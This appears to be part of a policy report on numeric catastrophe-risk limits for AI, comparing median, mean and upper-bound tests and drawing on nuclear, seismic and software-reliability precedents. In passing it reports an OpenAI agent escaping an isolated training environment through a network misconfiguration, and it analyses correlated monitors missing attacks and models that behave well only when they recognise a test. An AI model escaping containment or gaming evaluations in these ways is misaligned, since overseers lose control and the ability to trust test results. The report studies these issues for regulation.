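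The company usually makes the final decision as well. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which the company's leaders can approve or reject, with oversight from a board committee. Kumari reported in November 2026, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, that much of the industry's safety testing still took place inside the companies that build the models. California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general calls a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, but they describe the pressure one would expect to affect a company's estimates of its own models' risk.

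One remedy is to choose the method in advance. In the example with five models, a developer that had to name one before seeing any results would again have a 5% chance of passing. OIML likewise expects inspectors to state their decision rule before measuring anything. For AI, the developer would need to commit to the data sources, the pooling rule and the shape of the uncertainty as well as the confidence level. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, which also covered standardised verification procedures and accredited third-party verifiers, participants generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds.

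A developer can still build up to the limit when the method is fixed. OIML notes that wrong verdicts are more common when a production process makes many items close to the limit. If a developer keeps scaling a system until it barely passes, the chance of a breach will be near the permitted maximum every time.

Another remedy is an independent estimate, and some of the arrangements for one now exist. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reports that OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

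Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says the assessors have very narrow access. Only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, she says, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Even with full access, the assessors would not be estimating the probability of catastrophe, which a numeric limit requires. Apollo, for example, will examine four claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, but none of the four is such a probability. A regulator would still need someone outside the company to turn the findings into a number.

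### What to do in the undecided zone

A regulator who cannot show either compliance or breach has four main options: refuse, permit for a limited time, permit in stages, or demand more evidence. Refusal protects the public if the system breaches the limit and wastes its benefits if it complies. (Whether to refuse when nobody can produce a number at all is a harder question.)

A time-limited permit caps exposure to the risk. At a risk of 1 in 3,200 a year, three months of operation carry a risk of about 1 in 13,000. But four such permits in a row add up to the full annual risk, so this option helps only if the regulator learns more about the risk before each renewal.

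Staged permission limits what a system can affect while evidence accumulates. In November 2026, OpenAI described safety reviews that work this way. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) sets out the three stages. During research, models train in isolated environments without internet access. In internal deployment, employees use them for real work, and the models can access the internet and the company's messages and source code. In external deployment, customers can use them. OpenAI may stop training or withhold release if the evidence at a review falls short.

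Each stage also produces evidence for the next review. Before a public release, for instance, staff re-examine warnings from monitoring during internal use. The burden of proof lies, at least formally, with the people who want to proceed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and feedback. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration. Neither the reviews nor OpenAI's risk tiers have a published probability attached.

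Staging works only if the early stages are contained and somebody can stop the system in time. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a supposedly isolated training environment exploited a network misconfiguration to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but someone or something still has to give that order.

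Demanding more evidence makes sense when the evidence could change the decision at a reasonable cost. For example, a 5% rule rejects the estimate of 1 in 32,000 because it accepts only estimates no higher than 1 in 66,000. A study that halved the standard uncertainty would raise that threshold to about 1 in 26,000. The study would also shift the estimate itself, and if the original uncertainty was accurate, the new estimate would have about a 58% chance of meeting the new threshold. If the estimate had started at 1 in 1,500, the same study would have less than a 1% chance of leading to acceptance.

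The study of the 1 in 32,000 system causes no extra delay, because the regulator would otherwise have refused permission. At 1 in 100,000 she would have granted it, so waiting for a study delays the system's benefits. Suppose a wrong rejection loses a year of those benefits and a wrong acceptance does 19 times as much harm. With a 2.3% chance that acceptance is wrong, the expected harm from accepting for a year is 2.3% × 19, or about 0.43 years of benefits. Even a study certain to reveal the true risk would therefore justify waiting only about five months.

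In that case the regulator would do better to permit the system while the study runs. The expected harm from a month of operation is less than half a month's benefits, while a month of waiting gives up nearly a full month's benefits. At 1 in 32,000, where the chance of breach is 16%, waiting is better because the expected harm from a month of operation equals about three months' benefits. OpenAI chose to wait in August 2026. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and used smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behaviour.

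Permitting a system while studying it also requires that the regulator be able to withdraw permission if the results are bad. Once a developer has let anyone download a model, nobody can recall the copies, so the evidence has to come before release.

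## Median, mean or upper bound: which number is compared with the limit

The calculations in the previous section used lognormal distributions, which are bell curves on a logarithmic scale. Their long upper tail pulls the mean above the median, sometimes far above it, so a regulator has to decide whether the median, the mean or a high percentile such as the 95th must be below the limit.

A system passes a median test if its true risk is more likely than not to be below the limit. A mean test compares the limit with the average of all the possible risks, weighted by their probabilities. An upper-bound test uses a high estimate, here the 95th percentile, so the developer must in effect show with 95% confidence that the risk is below the limit.

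### The three tests on one case

Suppose three systems each have a median risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of the limit of 1 in 10,000. They differ only in their error factor, the 95th percentile divided by the median. The table gives the risks as chances in 10,000 a year, so the limit is 1.

| Error factor | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.5 | All three |
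| 30 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 3 | Median and mean |
| 100 | 0.1 | 5 | 10 | Median only |

With this median, a system passes the median test whatever its error factor, the mean test if its error factor is about 34 or less, and the upper-bound test if its error factor is 10 or less.

Estimates of AI risk can easily be uncertain enough for this to matter. Under the previous section's assumptions, SaferAI's range for ransomware damage has an error factor of about 14, and the running example's range has an error factor of 100.

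### How the mean overtakes the upper bound

Let *m* be the median, *F* the error factor and *s* the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the risk. The 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so *F* = e^(1.645*s*) and *s* = ln *F* / 1.645.

Any possible risk can be written as *m* × e^(*sz*), where *z* follows a standard bell curve with a height proportional to e^(−*z*²/2). To find the mean, you average e^(*sz*) over that curve, which means adding up e^(*sz* − *z*²/2) for every *z*. The exponent can be rearranged as *s*²/2 − (*z* − *s*)²/2. Its second part describes the same bell curve moved up by *s*, with the same total area, so the average is e^(*s*²/2). This gives:

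mean = *m* × e^(*s*²/2) = *m* × e^((ln *F*)² / 5.41)

For an error factor of 30, ln *F* is 3.40 and *s* is 2.07, so the mean is about 8.5 times the median.

The shifted curve also shows that the highest 5% of possible values account for about a quarter of the mean when the error factor is 5, two-thirds when it is 30, and 88% when it is 100.

The exponent in the mean grows with the square of *s*, while the exponent in the 95th percentile grows only in proportion to *s*. The mean therefore exceeds the 95th percentile when *s*²/2 is greater than 1.645*s*, which means *s* above 3.29 (an error factor above about 224). Beyond that point, the mean test is stricter than the upper-bound test, even though people usually think of the mean as a central estimate.

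This result needs a correction because a lognormal distribution has no maximum, while a probability cannot exceed 1. With the median of 1 in 100,000 used above, counting every value above 1 as 1 keeps the mean below the 95th percentile, however large the error factor. With smaller medians, the mean can still exceed the 95th percentile. For example, a system with a median risk of 1 in 20 million and an error factor of 1,000 has a 95th percentile of 1 in 20,000, which meets the limit, but its mean is about 1 in 5,800 even after the correction, which exceeds the limit.

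### Why nuclear regulators use the mean

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long compared mean values with numeric guidelines. One of its main measures is core damage frequency, the average number of accidents per reactor-year that damage the reactor core. NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3* is a guide for operators who want to change the terms of a plant's licence. If a change would raise the frequency by between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the operator must reasonably show that the plant's total stays below 1 in 10,000. NRC would not normally consider a larger increase.

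The figure equals the limit in this report's examples, but the harm is different because a reactor's core can be damaged without releasing much radiation. The corresponding guideline for a large early release of radioactive material is ten times stricter.

One reason to use the mean is consistency with the safety goals from which these guidelines derive. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) explains that the Commission intended those goals to be compared with mean values. (PRA stands for probabilistic risk assessment, which builds up an accident's probability from the failures that could cause it.) A regulator who compared medians with the same goals would in effect loosen them.

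The mean is also practical. In its answers to common questions about risk assessment, NRC points out that the mean is a single, clearly defined number and that it reflects the whole distribution, including the length of the tail, which does not affect the median. NRC admits that the mean has "no everyday intuitive meaning". Its staff considered requiring two numbers, such as the mean and the 90th percentile, but chose the mean alone.

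The NRC illustrates the choice with a plant whose median core damage frequency is 1 in 100,000, with an error factor of 10. The mean is 2.7 in 100,000, at the 76th percentile. Drouin and colleagues cite a 1997 NRC paper that found that the mean typically falls between the 70th and 80th percentiles. For a lognormal distribution, those percentiles correspond to error factors of roughly 6 to 16.

The nuclear precedent is therefore weaker for AI than it first appears. In a typical reactor study, the mean is moderately cautious and stays within a few multiples of the median. At an error factor of 100, the mean is at the 92nd percentile and is 50 times the median. NRC's experience with means close to the median doesn't establish that a mean so far above it is a good basis for a decision.

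NRC also considers more than the mean. The mean reflects uncertainty about inputs, such as equipment failure rates, and any doubts about the model that the analysts have expressed as probabilities. For the remaining doubts, NRC asks operators to identify alternative assumptions that would make the result less acceptable. They must then test the effect of these assumptions or explain why they don't apply. The result should generally still meet the guidelines under these assumptions. As the result approaches the guideline limits, NRC reviews the case more closely and expects the operator to identify the main contributors to the risk and say how realistically the analysis treats each one.

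An AI regulator could borrow this procedure but would have trouble with the rule that operators need to test only reasonable alternatives. An alternative is reasonable if the technical community broadly accepts it and it has at least as sound a basis as the assumption in use. Reactor engineers agree on enough for that rule to work, but someone with Hubinger's view of AI and someone who shares the doubts in the Breakthrough Journal would each be inclined to call the other's central assumption unreasonable. The regulator would have to name the alternatives, because otherwise a developer could leave out the ones most likely to put its system over the limit.

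Drouin and colleagues warn that analysts underestimate the mean if they treat the failure rates of identical components as independent when both rates come from the same data. The same error could occur with two AI monitors built on the same model. Suppose there is a 90% chance that each monitor misses 1 attack in 1,000, and a 10% chance that the design is poor and each misses 1 in 10. The average miss rate is about 1 in 92, and squaring it gives a chance of about 1 in 8,400 that an attack gets past both. But the 10% chance of a poor design is enough by itself to make that chance 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. The correct mean is therefore about eight times the squared average, even if, at any given miss rate, the two monitors miss attacks independently.

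### The dispute over earthquakes

Engineers who design dams and power stations need to know how often strong shaking will hit a site. Seismologists disagree about the faults and the physics, so analysts build a logic tree in which each branch is a possible model, weighted by how credible it is. Each path through the tree gives its own annual frequency for a given strength of shaking. Douglas, Ulrich and colleagues explain in *Comparison of the Ranges of Uncertainty Captured in Different Seismic-Hazard Studies* that many studies publish results for the mean, the median and various percentiles. The designer then has to choose among them.

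McGuire, Cornell and Toro argued in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* (2005) that the mean is always preferable when a decision needs a single figure. They wrote that it fits both modern interpretations of probability and the precedents of safety goals and cost-benefit analysis.

The link with cost-benefit analysis is easiest to see when a regulator makes many decisions. Suppose she approves 1,000 AI systems like the third one in the table above, each with a median risk of 1 in 100,000 a year and an error factor of 100. The medians add up to one catastrophe a century. But if the distributions are accurate, the correct average is the sum of the means, which is one catastrophe every two years. It is higher because a few of the systems are likely to be far more dangerous than the median. If all the systems share the same unknown flaw, the average is unchanged, but the catastrophes would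 come in a cluster or not at all.

The case for a stated percentile is that a mean test requires different levels of confidence for different systems. The means of the three systems in the table lie at about the 69th, 85th and 92nd percentiles. If each system's mean were exactly at the limit, the regulator would be 69% sure that the first complied and 92% sure that the third did, without having chosen either figure. Naming a percentile makes the required confidence an explicit policy choice. It also prevents one extreme branch with a small weight from determining whether a system passes, as can happen with the mean.

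Percentiles depend on how an analyst divides uncertainty between chance and ignorance. NRC describes that division as a modelling decision and not an absolute one. This is a problem because two analysts who agree on the overall probability of an event can report very different percentiles.

The hidden flaw from the first section shows how this could affect an AI system. The assessor there was 90% sure that the annual risk was 1 in 100,000 and saw a 10% chance that it was 1 in 100, so her median passes. A second analyst has the same information but treats the flaw as a chance event that occurs in one system in ten. He includes it in the risk itself and reports a risk of 1 in 1,000 with no uncertainty, so his median fails. Their 95th percentiles also differ by a factor of ten, but both means are about 1 in 1,000. A regulator who tested the median could therefore get either verdict from analysts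 with the same beliefs about the system.

The mean does not depend on where an analyst draws the boundary between chance and ignorance. This is a strong reason to prefer it for AI, where that boundary is especially unclear. For example, whether a capable group will attack next year could reasonably be treated as either. A regulator could try to set the boundary by rule, but she would have to do so for every uncertain factor in every model.

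The mean also has a weakness. Ake, a seismic specialist at NRC, and his co-authors warn that failing to capture uncertainty about the inputs can bias the mean hazard. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas used the ratio of the mean to the median as one measure of uncertainty when they compared thirty seismic studies of individual sites. This ratio would also be useful in an AI assessment. A ratio of 2 corresponds to an error factor of about 7. The systems in the table have ratios of 1.6, 8.5 and 50. A reader who saw the ratio of 50 would know that almost the whole mean came from uncertainty about the risk.

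### Upper bounds and distorted priorities

Regulators have long used upper bounds when assessing chemicals that may cause cancer. Laboratories often test animals at high doses, and analysts must then estimate the effect on people at much lower doses. A regulator who wants to be safe can use an upper bound on the chemical's potency, a figure that the true value probably doesn't exceed.

This can distort priorities when the regulator compares hazards. Suppose three chemicals each reach a million people. The table shows how many lifetime cancers the regulator would estimate for each chemical, depending on which figure it uses.

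| Chemical | Error factor | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 40 | 44 | 80 |
| Y | 10 | 10 | 27 | 100 |
| Z | 100 | 5 | About 250 | 500 |

Chemical Y looks worse than chemical X when the two are compared by their upper bounds, because its risk is less well understood. A regulator who relied on the upper bounds and could ban only one would ban Y, preventing 27 cancers on average, when banning X would have prevented 44.

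That objection supports using the mean, though people sometimes take it as a reason to use a "best estimate", which in practice may be the median. That would be a mistake, because the median can miss the most important hazard. Chemical Z has the lowest median harm of the three chemicals but by far the highest mean. Although an upper bound overstates every hazard, ranking the chemicals by it correctly identifies Z as the most harmful.

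The distortion also matters less when a regulator is checking one hazard against a fixed limit, because she isn't ranking hazards. If wrongly accepting a hazard is much worse than wrongly rejecting it, she may want a high estimate. But regulators usually have limited staff and have to prioritise. An AI regulator who ranked threats by their upper bounds might neglect a well-studied route for cyberattacks in favour of a speculative one with a lower mean risk.

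Upper bounds are more confusing when analysts calculate them from cautious inputs. Multiplying a cautious success rate by a cautious number of attacks gives a figure of unknown percentile, and the caution compounds with each factor. NRC wants its analysts to be realistic and describe their uncertainty, leaving decision-makers to apply caution afterwards. It quotes a warning from its advisory committee on reactor safety that caution at both stages can lead to self-deception or wasted resources. An AI developer that followed this advice would report the full distribution and let the regulator use the figure specified by law.

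### Choosing a test for AI

The median is the worst of the three for a limit on catastrophes. A system with a 51% chance of being perfectly safe and a 49% chance of causing a catastrophe every ten years would pass, because its median risk is zero. Once a system passes, the test also gives developers no reason to investigate a flaw they consider unlikely, because learning more cannot improve the result.

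The 95th percentile is better, but it ignores how high the risk could be beyond that point. Suppose the chance of the hidden flaw is 4% instead of 10%. The 95th percentile is then 1 in 100,000, and the system passes comfortably. It would still pass if the flaw raised the annual risk to 1 in 2. The mean is about 1 in 2,400 with the original flaw and 1 in 50 with this more dangerous one, so the system would fail in both cases if the mean were compared with the limit.

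Under an upper-bound test, greater uncertainty can even make a system easier to approve. If the mean of a lognormal distribution stays exactly at the limit while the spread widens, the 95th percentile first rises, reaching about 3.9 times the limit at an error factor of 15, and then falls. At an error factor of 100 it is only twice the limit, and beyond 224 it is below the limit, so the system passes. It passes because the assessors know less about it, although the overall probability of catastrophe has hardly changed.

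The mean avoids these problems, but it depends most on the part of the distribution that people know least about. Suppose that nearly all the branches in a risk model give a risk of 1 in 100,000, and one describes a route to catastrophe with a risk of 1 in 50. If that branch has a weight of 1%, the mean is about 2.1 in 10,000, which is over the limit, but a weight of 0.3% brings it down to about 0.7 in 10,000, which is under. Few people could say confidently which of these weights an untested theory of AI catastrophe deserves.

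A mean calculated by Monte Carlo sampling can be inaccurate when the uncertainty is large. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the distribution divided by the square root of the number of draws. For the system with an error factor of 100, the standard deviation is about 50 times the mean, so after 10,000 draws the standard error is still about half the mean. The calculated mean is also more likely to be too low than too high, because most runs contain too few of the rare high values. With an error factor of 5, the same number of draws gives a standard error of about 1% of the mean.

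The mean is the best default because, of the three, only it equals the overall probability of catastrophe, which the limit is meant to restrict. It also gives some protection against extreme values. Because a risk can't be negative, if the mean is within the limit, there is at most a 5% chance that the true risk is more than 20 times the limit, whatever the shape of the distribution. Adding an upper-bound test would tighten this, but for a lognormal distribution the test has an effect only if its threshold is below about 3.9 times the limit.

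A regulator can also check how much a mean depends on the tail of the distribution. In the system with an error factor of 100, suppose she distrusts the highest 5% of values and replaces them all with the 95th percentile, 1 in 1,000. The mean falls from 5 to about 1.1 in 10,000, so the system still fails, and disputes about the far tail don't affect the verdict. In the system with the single extreme branch, however, the verdict depends on a weight that nobody can defend to within a factor of three. She would do better to treat that system as undecided and ask for evidence about the branch than to let a small difference in someone's guess decide the verdict. If experts cannot agree on any weight, there is no single distribution from which to calculate a mean, and she needs a different rule.

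## How much confidence to require and how much testing can supply

A regulator who hasn't decided whether a system meets the risk limit needs evidence that could settle the question. The most direct evidence comes from running the system many times and counting its failures. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, she can calculate in advance how many runs she would need.

### What a run without failures can show

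Let *p* be the probability that the system fails on one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability that it completes *n* of them without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A system right at the limit has *p* = 0.0001, and the regulator wants such a system to pass the test no more than 5% of the time, so 0.9999^*n* must be at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999, or about 30,000 trials. Dividing three by the limit gives about the same answer, because ln 0.05 is about −3.

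| Confidence | Failure-free trials for 1 in 10,000 | Failure-free trials for 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6,900 | 69,000 |
| 95% | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 99% | 46,000 | 460,000 |
| 99.9% | 69,000 | 690,000 |

Raising the required confidence adds less testing than tightening the risk limit. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence takes 2.3 times as many trials, while a limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many.

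The test can also reject a system that meets the limit. A system whose true failure probability is half the limit has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. If the regulator allows one failure, she needs about 47,000 trials for the same confidence.

The 95% means that a borderline system would pass the test only one time in twenty. It isn't the probability that this system complies, which also depends on what the regulator believed beforehand. Suppose she thought there was a 90% chance that the failure probability was 1 in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it was 1 in 100,000. After 30,000 successes, she should still think there is a 38% chance that it is 1 in 10,000.

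With an annual limit of 1 in 10,000, she also has to decide what counts as a trial. If a trial is a year of operation, she needs 30,000 years of operation. If it is one attempted attack, she has to divide the limit among all the attempts in a year. With 1,000 capable attempts a year, any of which would cause a catastrophe if it succeeded, the limit per attempt is 1 in 10 million, and showing that the system meets it takes 30 million trials.

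### Where testing ran out for aircraft software

Aviation engineers have faced the same problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of about 1.1 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. Tracking how reliability improves as programmers fix bugs doesn't make the testing short enough either. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to one experimental program and found that its programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear.

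They found an exception for software that rarely receives an input but that engineers can test quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 1.3 years. Flight controls don't qualify because they handle ten or more inputs a second. An AI model that rarely receives a truly dangerous request might qualify, especially since its developer can test many copies in parallel. For AI, it is harder to know whether the tests resemble real requests than to run enough of them.

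*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines how much someone with no prior opinion about a system's failure rate can learn from a failure-free run. One way to model such a person is to treat every failure rate λ as equally plausible before testing. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the plausibility of λ is proportional to e^(−λ*t*₀). Averaging the chance of surviving a further *t* hours, e^(−λ*t*), over these rates gives *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). This is one half when *t* equals *t*₀, so even odds of surviving another billion hours require a billion failure-free hours of testing.

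The formula also works for years. After *T* years without a catastrophe, the chance of one in the next year is 1 / (*T* + 1), so someone who started with no opinion would need 9,999 such years to reach 1 in 10,000. That would bring their mean estimate down to the limit, but being 95% confident that the true risk is below the limit would take about three times as long.

Other evidence has to fill the gap, and Littlewood and Strigini found that most of it is weak. A developer's track record is one example. If all *n* of its earlier products met their requirement, and the assessor again starts with no opinion, the chance that the next one does is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). If a developer's last ten models all complied, the eleventh still has a 1-in-12 chance of not complying, even assuming it is much like the others.

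Very reliable software exists. According to *Reasoning about epistemic uncertainty* (2013), the flight controls of Airbus fleets have been used very extensively with apparently no critical failure. That record is good evidence now, but it did not exist when the aircraft first carried passengers.

### When the claim itself may be wrong

If testing can't settle the matter, assessors have to rely partly on judgement, usually expressed as confidence in a claim. UK regulators faced such a claim in the early 1990s when licensing the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. Its software-based protection system was originally required to have a failure probability of no more than 1 in 10,000 each time the reactor called on it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, recount that industry experts could not agree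 that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. The regulators accepted the weaker figure, and later testing supported it with high confidence.

People once seemed to reason that since they were fairly confident the risk was 1 in 10,000, they could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as true. Bishop and colleagues worked out when this reasoning is valid. They used conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only the beliefs she can defend and assumes the worst about everything else.

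Suppose all she will say is that she is 1 − *x* confident that the failure probability is no higher than *y*. Her doubt is *x*. The most pessimistic beliefs consistent with this statement put the whole of 1 − *x* exactly at *y*, the worst value the claim allows, and the whole of *x* at 1, meaning certain failure. The overall probability of failure is then

(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

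With 95% confidence in a risk below 1 in 100,000, this comes to 0.05 + 0.00001 − 0.0000005, or about 5%. The claimed risk is ten times lower than the limit of 1 in 10,000, but the overall risk could be 500 times higher than the limit. To guarantee that the overall risk meets the limit, the assessor would need 99.991% confidence in the claim. Even if she claimed that the risk was zero, she would still need 99.99%, because under this rule her doubt cannot exceed the limit.

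The philosopher Toby Ord and his co-authors arrived at the same structure from a different direction. Scientists sometimes report that a disaster, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth, has a one-in-a-billion probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure assumes that the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

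P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

In one example, the reported chance of catastrophe is one in a billion, but the argument behind that figure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

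If *y* is the risk when the argument is sound, *x* is the chance that the argument is flawed, and we assume that catastrophe is certain when it is flawed, the formula becomes *x* + *y* − *xy*. The software rule is therefore the flawed-argument formula with the risk from a flawed argument set to its most pessimistic value, 1. The assessor in the first section who allowed for a possible hidden flaw used the same formula, with a 1-in-100 risk if the flaw existed.

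Ord and colleagues argue that a flaw in an extremely low risk estimate is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher than that it is lower, because practically any alternative figure is higher. They also argue that a safety case can be good enough even though some chance of error always remains. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces the chance that both are wrong, and the remaining doubt can become small enough to accept.

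They suggest asking separately whether the underlying theory and the model built from it are adequate, and whether the calculations are right. For SaferAI's cyber estimates, the theory would include the assumption that ability on hacking benchmarks carries over to real crime. The model would be the chain of estimates from the number of gangs to the damage per attack. An assessor who is 99% sure of each part is only about 97% sure that all three are right.

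### Whether the worst case is too harsh

The result depends heavily on P(*X* | not *A*), the risk if the claim is wrong. The table varies only this probability and keeps the claimed risk at 1 in 100,000 a year.

| Average annual risk if the claim is wrong | Overall risk at 95% confidence | Confidence needed to meet 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain catastrophe | 1 in 20 | 99.991% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 200 | 99.91% |
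| 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 99.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 17,000 | 91% |

The right confidence level for a limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore depends on how far the true risk might exceed it. A level of 95% is more than enough if the true risk in a breach would be 1 in 1,000, but far too low if it would be 1 in 10. The rule in the third section compares how bad the two possible errors would be but treats all breaches alike, so it has to be adjusted for the size of the breach.

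For most AI systems, it is implausible to assume that catastrophe is certain, and Bishop and colleagues call the bare rule too conservative to be useful. They show that a few successful trials quickly make it less conservative. In one of their examples, an expert is 95% confident that a system fails no more than once in 2,000 uses. The worst-case probability of failure on the next use is about 1 in 20 before any trials, 1 in 75 after one success, 1 in 430 after ten, and 1 in 1,140 after fifty.

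Operation without failures is evidence against high failure rates, because a system that always fails would have failed immediately, and one that fails half the time would almost certainly have failed within ten trials. Strigini (2023) notes in workshop slides that as safe operation accumulates, you can infer that even an unlucky system cannot be very bad.

If the assessor is 95% confident in the claim of 1 in 100,000, the same method needs a little over 200 failure-free trials to bring the worst-case probability of failure on the next trial down to 1 in 10,000. Without the prior claim, she would have needed thousands. But the result depends mostly on her prior confidence, so it is justified only if she had good reason for her 95%. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that the expensive analyses behind such claims often turn out to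 be wrong, and that this can happen without any wrongdoing.

Bishop and colleagues attach other conditions. The trials must represent real use, and whoever judges the results must catch every failure. The worst case for the next trial differs from the worst case for a long series, so an assessor can't just multiply it by the number of trials in a system's lifetime. If each trial is a year of operation, 200 trials aren't feasible.

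*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) finds that under some starting beliefs, once software has failed in testing, no amount of failure-free operation can restore the required confidence. The failure rules out the possibility that the software was free of faults, and much of a conservative assessor's confidence may have depended on that possibility. Fixing the fault doesn't restore her earlier confidence, because the fix may introduce a new one. AI developers who retrain a model after each bad result face the same difficulty.

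The bare rule still helps a regulator see what to ask. Someone who claims 95% confidence should also have to say how high the risk would be in the other 5% of cases, and defend that figure separately.

### A legal precedent from nuclear waste

US law has a precedent for setting a risk limit and a confidence level together. The rules for the nuclear waste repository in New Mexico (40 CFR Parts 191 and 194) limit the probability that releases of radioactive material exceed each of two amounts, allowing a higher probability for the smaller amount. The rules also require 95% confidence that the mean result complies.

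That is different from requiring 95% confidence that the true risk is below the limit. The mean already includes the uncertainty in the model, so the main remaining doubt is whether the analysts have drawn enough random samples to calculate the mean accurately.

Suppose an AI system's risk estimate has an error factor of 100 and a mean at half the limit. A rough bell-curve calculation suggests that analysts need about 6,800 draws from the risk model for 95% confidence that the mean complies. If the mean is only 10% below the limit, they need about 550,000. Analysts can make these draws with enough computer time, but more draws don't justify more confidence in the model itself, because an estimate that omits a route to catastrophe will still be wrong however precise it becomes.

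An AI law could usefully copy both features, with one ceiling for events above the 50-death threshold and a lower one for much larger disasters. It would still need a way to handle doubts about the model.

### Testing models for rare behaviour

Developers can run far more tests on an AI model than engineers could run on a flight computer, but users send the model far more queries than developers do. A typical test set has hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If a model gives no bad answers to 900 test queries, the rule of three lets developers be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1 in 300 queries produce a bad answer.

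In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from the same queries by measuring how close each one comes to producing a harmful answer. A model's answers vary between attempts, so a query it refuses in testing might still get a harmful answer once in a million attempts. The researchers call this chance the query's elicitation probability, measure it for every test query, and look at how the highest value grows as the number of queries increases.

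The growth follows a regular pattern. Suppose the most dangerous of 10 queries has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of producing the harmful answer, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. Multiplying the number of queries by 100 halved the exponent from 8 to 4. If the pattern continues, another hundredfold increase halves it again to 2, so the most dangerous of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100 chance. The actual method fits a straight line to the ten highest values, after transforming them so that this pattern becomes linear.

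Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this task, 72% were. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a lognormal distribution. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give the developer false reassurance.

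This is an advance on counting failures, but it doesn't give a regulator enough for a numeric limit. The forecasts have no confidence levels, and Jones and colleagues list adding uncertainty estimates as future work. Most of the experiments measured the chance of one specific answer or keyword, such as "bleach" in instructions for making chlorine gas. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe from these results requires all the other steps of a risk model.

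The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. Attackers have good reason to look for queries that testers missed.

Trials can also be less independent than they look. Suppose a developer runs 30,000 tests, consisting of 300 scenarios with 100 rewordings each. If the model handles all rewordings of a scenario the same way, there are only 300 independent trials, and they show a failure probability below 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that assuming independence can make an assessment far too optimistic, and gives a way to calculate conservative bounds for an assessor who doubts that assumption.

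A model that can recognise tests causes a worse problem. Suppose it would misbehave with probability *q* in real use but always behaves well when it recognises a test, which happens in a fraction *r* of tests. The failure rate in testing is then (1 − *r*) × *q*. If the model recognises 90% of tests, the developer needs 300,000 failure-free trials to show what 30,000 would otherwise show. At 99% the developer needs 3 million, and at 100% no number of trials is enough. The developer can't correct for this without knowing *r*, and a model good at recognising tests may also recognise the tests meant to measure *r*.

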